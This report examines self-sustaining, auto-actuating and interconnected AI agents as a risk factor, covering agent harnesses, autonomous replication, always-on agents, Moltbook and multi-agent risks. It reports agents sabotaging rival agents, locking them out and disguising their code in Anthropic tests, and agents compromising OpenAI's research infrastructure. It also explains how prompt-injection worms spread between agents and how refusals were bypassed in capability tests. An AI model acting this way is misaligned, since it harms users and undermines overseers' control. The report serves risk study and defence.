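# Self-sustaining and auto-actuating AI systems as a risk factor

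## What would it mean for an AI system to sustain and direct its own operation?

An AI agent is a program that lets a trained model take actions on a computer, receive the results, and act again. People already leave agents to work alone on software, email and sometimes trading. Some researchers worry about a further step, agents that could keep running with no person behind them, because people normally stop an unwanted program by switching it off or no longer paying for it. How serious this worry is depends first on what an agent needs to run and who provides it. One way to find out is to consider what would stop an ordinary coding agent on a rented server, and when, if nobody touched it again.

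Left unattended, an AI agent would usually soon stop by itself, either because it had finished its task or because it had asked its user a question and was waiting for an answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median run of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and that in early January 2026 only about one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But a user can set an agent to run on a timer or tell it to keep looking for work, and then whether it keeps going depends on the systems it runs on.

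### The parts of an agent

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can then run the model to get output, a process called inference. Compute means the chips and machine time that training and inference use. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no company controls where those models run. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on servers they control, and customers' software sends requests to those servers over the internet.

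The model file does nothing on its own. A harness, called "scaffolding" in many papers, is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four simple agents this way, and the loop they used is still the basic one. The harness sends the model a text containing a goal and the kinds of action it can take. The model may write some reasoning, then writes the action it picks, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the command and its result to the text, and sends the longer text back. An agent is a model running in this loop. Hardware problems aside, it can therefore fail if the harness crashes, even though the weights are still intact on a disk, or if the harness loses its connection to the model.

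### What a running agent depends on

The loop depends on accounts, machines, power and factories, all of which people supply. The times below are rough, and each assumes that only the supplier in question stops.

| Layer | Who supplies it today | How soon the agent would stop if the supplier did |
|---|---|---|
| The process (the running harness) | The user or company that started it | At once |
| The weights | The developer, on its own servers; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy | At once if the model runs elsewhere; never if a copy is already on the machine |
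| The machine | A cloud company, or the agent's owner | At once |
| Accounts and money | A human sponsor | Days to months, when the credit runs out or a login expires |
| The network | Internet providers | At once if the model runs elsewhere; otherwise the agent runs on, cut off from the world |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators, with batteries and generators at the data centre | Hours to days |
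| Spare parts | Hardware makers, and the technicians who fit the parts | Months to years |
| Chip manufacture | A handful of factories; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips | Years, as the existing chips wear out |

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call today's agents "resource-dependent". A human sponsor provides the accounts, compute and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. The sponsor's bills cover inference, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. If a timer kept restarting the abandoned coding agent, it would probably run until a prepaid balance ran out or a payment card expired, long before a worn-out fan stopped it.

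The bottom three rows differ because workers at the power company or the chip factory don't know that the agent exists and don't need to. An agent that could pay to rent a server would get electricity, repairs and newer hardware as part of the rental. It could run for years without a sponsor and still depend on the work of many people. Only a self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with machines and industry that could survive and multiply if all humans were gone, would have to provide these things itself.

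### Self-sustaining, auto-actuating, interconnected

A system is self-sustaining if it can keep running, repair faults and secure what it needs without human help. Systems can meet this definition to different degrees. Maintaining software is the easier part, and engineers have long worked on it under the name autonomic computing, which aims at systems that configure, optimise, protect and heal themselves. In the design that *AI for Next Generation Computing* (2022) describes, one module monitors the system, others analyse the warnings and plan a response, and an executor carries out the plan after checks that it will work. Such a system can restart a failed service, but it does not earn the money to pay for its server. Physical upkeep, such as fitting a new disk, refuelling a generator or making a chip, is harder.

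Qu and colleagues describe a "self-sovereign agent" that falls in the middle of this range. It works without real-time human oversight, obtains enough resources to fund itself, can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and changes its behaviour when conditions change. They define four levels of progress towards such an agent. A level 1 agent runs on a sponsor's money. A level 2 agent covers its own costs but runs on one host, so whoever controls that host can still switch it off. A level 3 agent sets up copies on new hosts faster than anyone takes them down, and a level 4 agent also revises its own tools, strategies and code. Even a level 4 agent acts through digital interfaces and rents its machines, so "self-sovereign" means independent of a sponsor but not of the data-centre industry.

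A system is auto-actuating if it can start and carry out actions without a person triggering or approving each one. Even a nightly backup script meets this definition in a limited sense, but an agent also takes actions that nobody specified in advance. A system can be auto-actuating without being self-sustaining, and vice versa. For example, an agent may choose its own actions while relying on a person to pay for its operation, and a self-healing database may keep itself running for years without choosing any of its actions.

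"Auto-actuating" is not an established term. Papers mostly use the terms autonomy, agency and replication, and they define them differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and grades it by the user's role, from operator (least autonomy) to observer (most). *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "autonomy" for how people and the agent divide control and review, and "agency" for how far the agent's actions reach. It treats reversibility as part of agency, which seems right because a manager's approval of a deletion does not make the file recoverable.

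*Against Coercion* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent to auto-actuation, which it calls "action initiation". According to the paper, most publicly available language models lack it because engineers build them to wait for a request, and future systems will have it as companies put models into software that runs continuously. The structure of the loop supports the claim about current models. The weights run only when called, and the design of the harness determines whether the call comes from a person, a timer or an incoming email. Giving an agent this thin kind of initiative takes a line or two of code, but getting it to act sensibly is harder and depends on the model.

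The third term, interconnected, describes a system that can pass messages, tasks or commands to other AI systems or to physical equipment. Interconnection matters here because a group of systems may have abilities that its members lack. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that ExxonMobil engineers wrote for internal use, observes that several agents with shared tools can produce autonomous behaviour that no single component accounts for. A reviewer who tests each agent alone could miss this behaviour.

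### Capability, permission and propensity

"This agent can run by itself" may mean that it is able to (capability), that someone lets it (permission), or that it tends to do so unasked (propensity). Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish what a system is able to do from what it is permitted to do, just as an employee may be able to do a job but still need a signature before starting. They rate each system's capability and permission on separate five-step scales. A review of risk, reversibility and accountability sets the permitted level, which cannot exceed the capability rating. At the lowest permitted level, an agent carries out one task when a person calls it. At the highest, the agent makes and executes decisions within policies that people set in advance. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay on the lower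 three steps.

Their scheme has no scale for propensity. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI does cover propensity, in the *Safety & Security Chapter* that the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. The chapter lists operating autonomously and self-replicating among the capabilities that are sources of risk. It lists harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals under propensities, which it describes as "inclinations or tendencies". Another group, "affordances", covers permission and other facts about a model's surroundings, including tool access, computing power and the level of human oversight.

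In the months around the start of 2026, Claude Code's ability to work without human input differed from its permission and its tendency to do so. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But the default settings required the user to approve every action, and newer users turned on full automatic approval only about 20% of the time. On the most complex tasks, the model asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

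That conclusion is plausible, though the numbers support it only loosely. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while Claude Code's 45 minutes is how long the software ran. Anthropic also warns that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have affected how often the model asked questions. If so, part of what looks like the model's own tendency comes from settings people chose.

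Much of the testing also confuses capability with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, although designers can set autonomy separately. We can infer from a high score that an agent could work alone, but very little about whether anyone lets it or whether it would try.

### From self-reproducing automata to ARA

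In the 1940s, decades before AI agents, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation would be enough for an automaton to reproduce itself. He answered with a design on an imaginary grid, where each cell is in one of 29 states and changes by fixed rules according to its neighbours. A pattern on the grid, called the universal constructor, reads a description from a tape and builds the machine described. It then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine, which can do the same. Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

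An AI system already has something like the tape in von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, since its weights and harness are files that any computer can copy. But von Neumann's automaton runs on a grid with an unlimited supply of blank cells, so his explanation of how a machine could copy itself leaves out how it would pay for power and parts.

Kinniment and colleagues brought cost back in. They worked in the team that became METR, and gave the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to a cluster of four abilities. In Kinniment and colleagues' definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

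- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn that income, or whatever else it has, into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The team deliberately left breaking out of a developer's control off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone stole or leaked the weights, when the system would have nothing to break out of. The threshold mattered to them because once a system can multiply outside human control, testing one copy no longer puts much of a bound on the possible harm, and one has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. Like the self-sovereign agent, a system capable of ARA could still depend on people for all the infrastructure underlying the machines it rents.

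Others define the threshold differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which reports one of the later self-replication experiments, quotes a version from Anthropic that gives more weight to exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving when nobody intervenes to stop the model.

The 2023 test results are now only of historical interest. The team tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, on 12 tasks chosen to be easier than ARA, ranging from finding a password in a filesystem to carrying out a complete phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them "far from capable of ARA". It also warned that the tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models. The tests were designed to measure only capability, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer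 replaced the refusal with a line such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue.

In one task that came close to self-maintenance, the agent had to make sure that its own harness would always restart after a crash. The agent wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong file, then tested it by issuing a command to kill the harness. The agent kept running because the researchers had put a dummy program on that machine and were running the real harness elsewhere.

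## Do today's AI agents start and direct their own actions?

Today's agents direct much of what they do, but they start it only in a limited sense. A model runs only when an outside program calls it, although some agents can schedule their own next run.

### The loop and its triggers

A run starts when a message or event triggers the harness to assemble a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of tools, any saved notes and the message or event itself. The model then repeatedly writes actions for the harness to carry out. Before carrying out each action, the harness checks it against the agent's permissions, and it may block the action or ask a person to approve it. The run ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or number of steps.

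An agent can repeat its loop many times without human involvement, and the model usually determines when the work is finished. The model has no part in starting the run unless an earlier run set up the trigger.

A user's request is the most familiar way to start an AI agent, but timers and outside events are now ordinary triggers too. Users can have ChatGPT check dashboards every morning, or update a presentation when new feedback arrives by email, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Inside OpenAI, a bug report in the chat program Slack can start an investigation by Dots, the company's newer personal agents, according to the launch announcement quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026). An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. When OpenAI measured how many agents its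 researchers run at once, it had to count subagents as well as the agents people had launched directly (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026).

A person set up each of these triggers but may know little about the individual runs. Someone who types a request knows that a run has started, and someone who sets a timer knows roughly when runs happen. But with an event trigger, a stranger can start a run by sending an email, and with subagents, the user may not know how many are running.

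### Always-on agents

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A periodic "heartbeat" wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a documentation page from January, gives the standard wake-up message. It instructs the model to read a file of notes if one exists and to consider outstanding tasks, and it includes the line "Checkup sometimes on your human". The harness sends this text where a user's message would normally go, so the model receives it in the same form as a user's request, even though nobody typed it at the time.

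Most heartbeats should lead to no action. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025) describes a version in which the model had to return a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, so that users would not get a message every half hour. Hermes, a similar agent made by Nous Research, also has a precaution against busywork. According to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the wake-up text includes an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. This precaution suggests that a model woken with nothing to do will sometimes do unnecessary work.

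Users can change the interval or turn the heartbeat off, but the agent also has some control over its own timing. *Heartbeat and Cron*, a set of notes on OpenClaw's timers, quotes Alex Krentsel as saying that the heartbeat lets OpenClaw "schedule for itself things to check in on", such as an hourly review of outstanding projects. In such a case, a person installed the scheduler and the model decided what to schedule.

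The large companies now sell the same idea to ordinary users. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched a similar agent, Muse. Each Dot works on its own cloud computer with a browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Both Muse and Dots can access email, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

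Unprompted, a Dot mostly reads and makes suggestions. OpenAI restricts its background research to read-only tools, so it can search a user's connected apps but not change anything in them. Keverenge describes a demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. These are the company's own examples. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) gives some independent support. Ortiz, a self-described sceptic of agents, set up a Dot, typed nothing further and began to receive observations that Ortiz found amazing.

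The restriction to reading is a matter of permission, since the same Dot can send an invoice or change a document when its user allows it. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the Dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Users can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and OpenAI reserves a few jobs, such as changing a password, for the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts. How much a Dot does on its own therefore varies between users, even though the underlying model is the same.

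### One wake-up, step by step

Suppose Ana, a freelance translator, has an always-on agent that wakes every 30 minutes. It can read her mail and calendar but needs her approval to send anything. The table shows one run, at 9:30 on a Tuesday. "Chose" means only that neither Ana nor the harness's programmers specified the outcome, though the model's training shaped all of its choices.

| What happens | What a person set beforehand | What the model chose |
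|---|---|---|
| The timer fires and the harness calls the model | The interval and the wording of the wake-up message | Nothing |
| The model reads its notes, which mention an unpaid invoice from March | The instruction to read the notes first | Most of the notes' contents, on earlier runs |
| The model looks through new mail: a newsletter, and a client's request for an earlier deadline | Access to the mailbox | Which messages to open and how far back to search |
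| The model takes up the deadline and leaves the invoice for later | A general instruction to consider outstanding tasks | The task |
| The model checks the calendar, finds two free mornings and drafts a reply that accepts the new date; the harness holds the draft for Ana | The tools, and the rule about approval | The steps, the wording and the decision to accept |
| The model writes new notes and schedules an extra wake-up at noon to see whether Ana has approved the draft | The place where notes go, and the scheduler | What to record, and the time of the next run |

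Ana asked only for help with outstanding tasks, and the model inferred that it should write a reply to this client. If she deleted the approval rule, the model could do the same work and the client would receive a promise that Ana had not seen.

On the first day, the notes contain what Ana wrote. After a few weeks of wake-ups, most of the text that shapes a run could be what the model wrote in earlier runs, and a mistaken note ("Ana prefers to accept early deadlines") could steer many later decisions. Ana would then direct the agent only through the wake-up message, the tools, the permissions and any corrections she makes. An agent like this directs itself over weeks, even though each run lasts only a few minutes.

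### How far unaided work reaches

An agent that picks its own tasks also has to be able to finish them. OpenAI and METR published measurements related to this ability in November 2026, but they measured different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. It estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing inference code, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

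The data come from real tasks, which is a strength, but the researchers chose which ones to delegate. If they kept for themselves the tasks they expected agents to fail at, the figures would overstate what agents can do across the whole job. The rise from March to October would understate the improvement in agents if the researchers delegated harder tasks as the year went on.

According to OpenAI's September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities.

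METR tests AI agents on a fixed set of tasks. It measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and uses this as the task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, uses an 80% success rate.

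The original METR plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Extrapolated over three more doublings, the best models a year later would reach about 40 hours, a full working week. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

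*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A constant doubling time can therefore hide differences in difficulty, since going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

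A larger problem is that the horizons may not carry over to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. The comparison mixes several methods, so the exact ratios probably don't mean much. But if ErnestScribbler's estimate of the errors in the human times is about right, those errors are too small to explain a factor of 33.

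An unattended agent's reliability matters as much as the length of the tasks it can complete. Suppose an agent has to complete ten tasks in a row, each depending on the one before. If it has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each task, its chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a 50% chance at each task, the figure is about 0.1%. Agents can do better if they detect failures and try again, and worse if they build on mistakes they missed.

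METR's results suggest that judgement is the main weakness, and OpenAI's figures fit this, since its researchers handed over little high-level planning. Agents now often complete hours of checkable work alone, but they are much less dependable at deciding what is worth doing and whether a result is any good. An agent told only to look for useful work has to make both of those judgements, so it is probably worse at directing itself than at carrying out a task that someone has defined.

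### Whether the goals are the agent's own

Some philosophers and biologists would say that none of this amounts to self-direction, however long the tasks become. Their argument starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. Their standard example is a living cell, whose chemical reactions build the membrane and enzymes that keep those reactions going. If the reactions stop for long, the cell falls apart.

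According to this argument, something has goals of its own only if events can be good or bad for it. Events can be good or bad for a cell because its existence depends on what it does. A program's existence doesn't depend on what it does in this way, because people make and maintain the machine it runs on. Any goals we attribute to the program therefore belong to the people who wrote or use it.

Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets both its target and its computational environment from someone else. Jaeger adds that computers separate software from hardware, which organisms do not, and that algorithms work on well-defined problems, while most problems in an organism's world are not well defined. Jaeger concludes that true agency in machines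 is extremely unlikely to emerge from the present approach, so policy should concentrate on the dangers of existing narrow AI.

Other versions are more open to artificial agents. Ezequiel Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), points out that self-production is all or nothing, since a cell either holds together or does not. To respond to conditions as better or worse, a system must also regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival, which Di Paolo calls adaptivity. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), turn both requirements into design principles for AI. They argue that a body and sensors are not enough to give a robot its own perspective, but leave open the possibility that engineers will one day build a system that meets the requirements.

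Ana's agent clearly fails them. It doesn't produce its weights or its server, and nothing in its loop depends on whether it continues to exist. If she forgot to pay the server bill, the agent would keep drafting replies to clients until the server shut down, unless its instructions covered bills.

The usual reply is that a system's danger depends on what it does, wherever its goals come from. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an early cybernetics paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, similarly judges purpose by what a system does. It counts behaviour as purposeful if the system corrects its course by feedback from a goal, and one of its examples is a target-seeking torpedo. A navy chooses the torpedo's target and the torpedo has no stake in hitting it, but it still endangers the ship's crew.

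The events of 2026 support the reply on this point. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It could decide that the agents were doing damage without settling whether they had goals of their own. This case doesn't refute Jaeger's argument, which concerns what goals are and doesn't imply that systems without intrinsic goals will stay within the limits people set. One can accept the argument in full and still expect an agent to pursue a borrowed goal by harmful means. The weak step is concluding from "no true agency" that the risks of autonomous systems are a low priority.

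The origin of goals still matters, though, because it helps us predict behaviour. An organism's goals grow out of staying alive, so we can expect nearly any animal to resist being killed. An AI agent's goals come from its training and the text it is given, so the same agent may pursue something different after someone edits a file. Its owner can correct it far more easily than anyone could correct a wolf, but a stranger who gets text into its notes can redirect it just as easily. We also can't assume that an agent will protect its own existence as an animal would, so researchers have to test whether agents do so unasked.

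The biological argument also makes self-maintenance important in a way its proponents may not have intended. An agent that earned enough to rent its servers would still depend on other people's factories for every part, so it would not be self-producing in Maturana and Varela's sense. A self-sufficient AI that made its own chips and power plants would come much closer. Jaeger could still object that its software remained separate from its hardware, but it would be hard to argue that the system had nothing at stake if its factories stopped.

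## What changes when AI agents are connected to one another and to machines?

Suppose one of Ana's clients also has an always-on agent. Her agent emails the client to accept a new deadline, the client's agent replies with an offer of another job, and the two agents agree on terms before Ana or the client has read anything. Each agent still runs in the same loop, but some of the text that shapes its runs now comes from a model with different instructions and a different owner.

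### How agents connect

The simplest connection links a model to a tool. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, is a standard format for such connections. A program called a server sends the harness a list of its tools, with each tool's description and required inputs, and the harness adds the list to the text the model reads. When the model writes a request in the right format, the harness forwards it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A developer can therefore connect a calendar or database once and use it with any agent that supports the standard. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that agents also increasingly use MCP to reach each other.

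Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to let agents work together directly. An agent publishes a "card", a short file that lists its skills and its address. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, and the first agent reports on its progress, asks for more information if necessary and sends back the result. Neither agent needs access to the other's notes, tools or reasoning, so two companies can connect their agents without opening their systems to each other. But the agent that sent the task has to judge the work from the result and the messages alone.

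Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. If several agents can edit the same files, one may write a note or some code that another reads hours later. Message networks, such as group chats and forums, have the widest reach, since thousands of agents whose owners have never met may read the same post. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw alone works with more than 50 messaging platforms.

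Physical equipment connects to an AI agent in much the same way as a software tool does. A program sends a command such as "close the valve", a controller in the machine turns the command into movement, and sensors report what happened.

### Moltbook

Researchers got their first look at a very large network of agents in January 2026, when Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that admits only AI agents, opened. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat prompted the model every four hours or more to browse the site and decide whether to post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion with crustacean symbolism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and appeared to be inventing a private language. Screenshots spread worldwide, and many people took them as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

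Moltbook's agent counts were misleading. In February, its homepage listed 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so more than a million agents had never written a post. Li recounts that the security company Wiz traced an earlier total of 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent. The site could not enforce its rule against human participation, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the interaction loop.

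Li used the heartbeat to estimate how much of the activity people were steering. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it by hand will make the intervals less even. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.16. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

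The measure has a weakness, which Li partly acknowledges. An agent may wake on time and find nothing worth posting about. If it posts at five wake-ups in a row, four hours apart, and then stays silent for 44 hours before its next post, its ratio is 1.33, and Li's method counts it as human-influenced even though no human intervened. Li also classified posts by content and found no relation to the timing, so the content does not corroborate the result.

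An outage provides better support. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so an agent could return only once a person had reconnected it. People closely involved with their agents would presumably reconnect them soonest. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than on the site as a whole. The outage also showed that these agents could do little to keep themselves on the site. Three quarters of those that Li had originally classed as autonomous disappeared from the later data, some perhaps because nobody logged them back in.

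The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the evidence against the viral stories is strong. Li examined six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separately found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

People also steered the agents that nobody was prompting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some left the model more freedom than others. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that firm limits in the instructions changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. A flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary persisted regardless of the instructions, which suggests that they came from the models.

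The agents influenced one another to some extent. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. They posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and wrote more hostile replies in threads that began with hostility. Disputes seldom escalated, because the agents tended to drop out. The upvote effect could have a human cause, since owners may prompt their agents more often once they become popular. But the spread of hostility within threads would be expected from models that continue the text they are given. Interacting doesn't seem to have made the agents generally dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) monitored OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and concluded that the interaction may not degrade their safety.

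Moltbook is thus poor evidence that connected agents develop purposes of their own, but better evidence that outsiders can exploit such a network. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Li's data, and *When Agents Talk* describes people who got around the site's checks to post spam and hidden instructions in bulk.

### Instructions that spread

Hidden instructions work because a model receives its owner's instructions, its notes and the messages it reads as one long text. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but the training is imperfect. A stranger can therefore take over part of what an agent does by putting an instruction in an email that the model then follows. This attack is called prompt injection. If the stranger also tells the agent to repeat the instruction in its own messages, the next agent that reads one may follow and repeat it too. If an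 agent saves the instruction in its notes, the harness will load it again on every later run.

The instruction spreads without changing any agent's weights, so it is much easier to pass on than a model. A few hundred words may be enough, while a large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes and need suitable hardware at the other end (worms that carry weights are a separate danger). Spreading the instruction also requires no income, because the owner of each affected agent already pays for the server and the inference.

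Researchers first showed in 2024 that a prompt could copy itself from one AI assistant to another, using simplified email assistants in a test environment. They named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. A later study, "Prompt Infection", showed that instructions could also spread through messages that agents send directly to each other, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recounts.

Zhang and colleagues tested software that people actually use. On a closed network, they ran an unmodified March 2026 version of OpenClaw with five different models and tried 2,250 times to pass an instruction from one agent to another, succeeding 63% of the time. The instruction travelled through as many as five agents in a row, and the chains faded mainly because models paraphrased the text until it lost its effect. Adapted versions of the instruction worked about as well against Hermes, which has separate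 code and additional protections, so the weakness probably lies in the general design.

An instruction will keep spreading if each affected agent passes it on to more than one new agent on average. At a 63% success rate, attempts on two others would be enough, and an agent in a busy group chat meets many more. But the rate is an average over several methods of attack, and paraphrasing would slow a real outbreak. Owners can also use OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine and blocked the attack completely in the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the publicly visible OpenClaw set-ups they examined had the controls that would stop the spread turned on.

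Stronger models may be harder to mislead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes a test in which an agent made decisions, such as choosing routes, using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning of this, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. When the lies were frequent, the Sonnet models chose correctly about 62% of the time, while Mythos 5, a stronger model, stayed near 85%. This is only indirect evidence about worms, because noticing a false report is different from refusing a planted instruction.

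### Agents that share work

Connecting agents can also be useful. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. But the group used about four times as much inference, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents were not told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of inference. The group did better mostly because its members could choose where to look, build tools and specialise.

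The results were worse when Anthropic gave agents incompatible tasks. It started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked them to convert a Python program on a fourth machine, each into a different language, so at most one could succeed. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model.

The models quickly assumed that the others were interfering on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, although nothing in the task called for it. They shut down rival programs, locked other agents out of the shared machine and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another agent's. Some of the code they wrote copied itself, but the models did not copy themselves.

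How the fights ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made a truce often left apologies in shared files, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their tasks. These contests were peaceful, but if the agents had been working for three real users, two of those users would have lost the work they asked for because of an agreement they had no part in.

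The 98% figure describes how conflicts ended, not how many Mythos 5 agents attacked first. Anthropic gives no percentage for the attacks and says only that it saw them "consistently". The experiment also guaranteed a conflict and gave agents enough access to the shared machine to lock each other out, so it shows a propensity to escalate in that situation but doesn't measure how often the situation arises. Anthropic designed the test after observing similar behaviour in real use, so the situation does arise. Ordinary precautions would probably prevent much of the damage. For example, a company could give each agent its own copy of the program, or withhold permission to change other agents' accounts.

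### Which dangers need a connection

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents into three types, based on what the agents are trying to achieve. In miscoordination, the agents' goals are compatible but they fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm each other or the people around them. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other's work.

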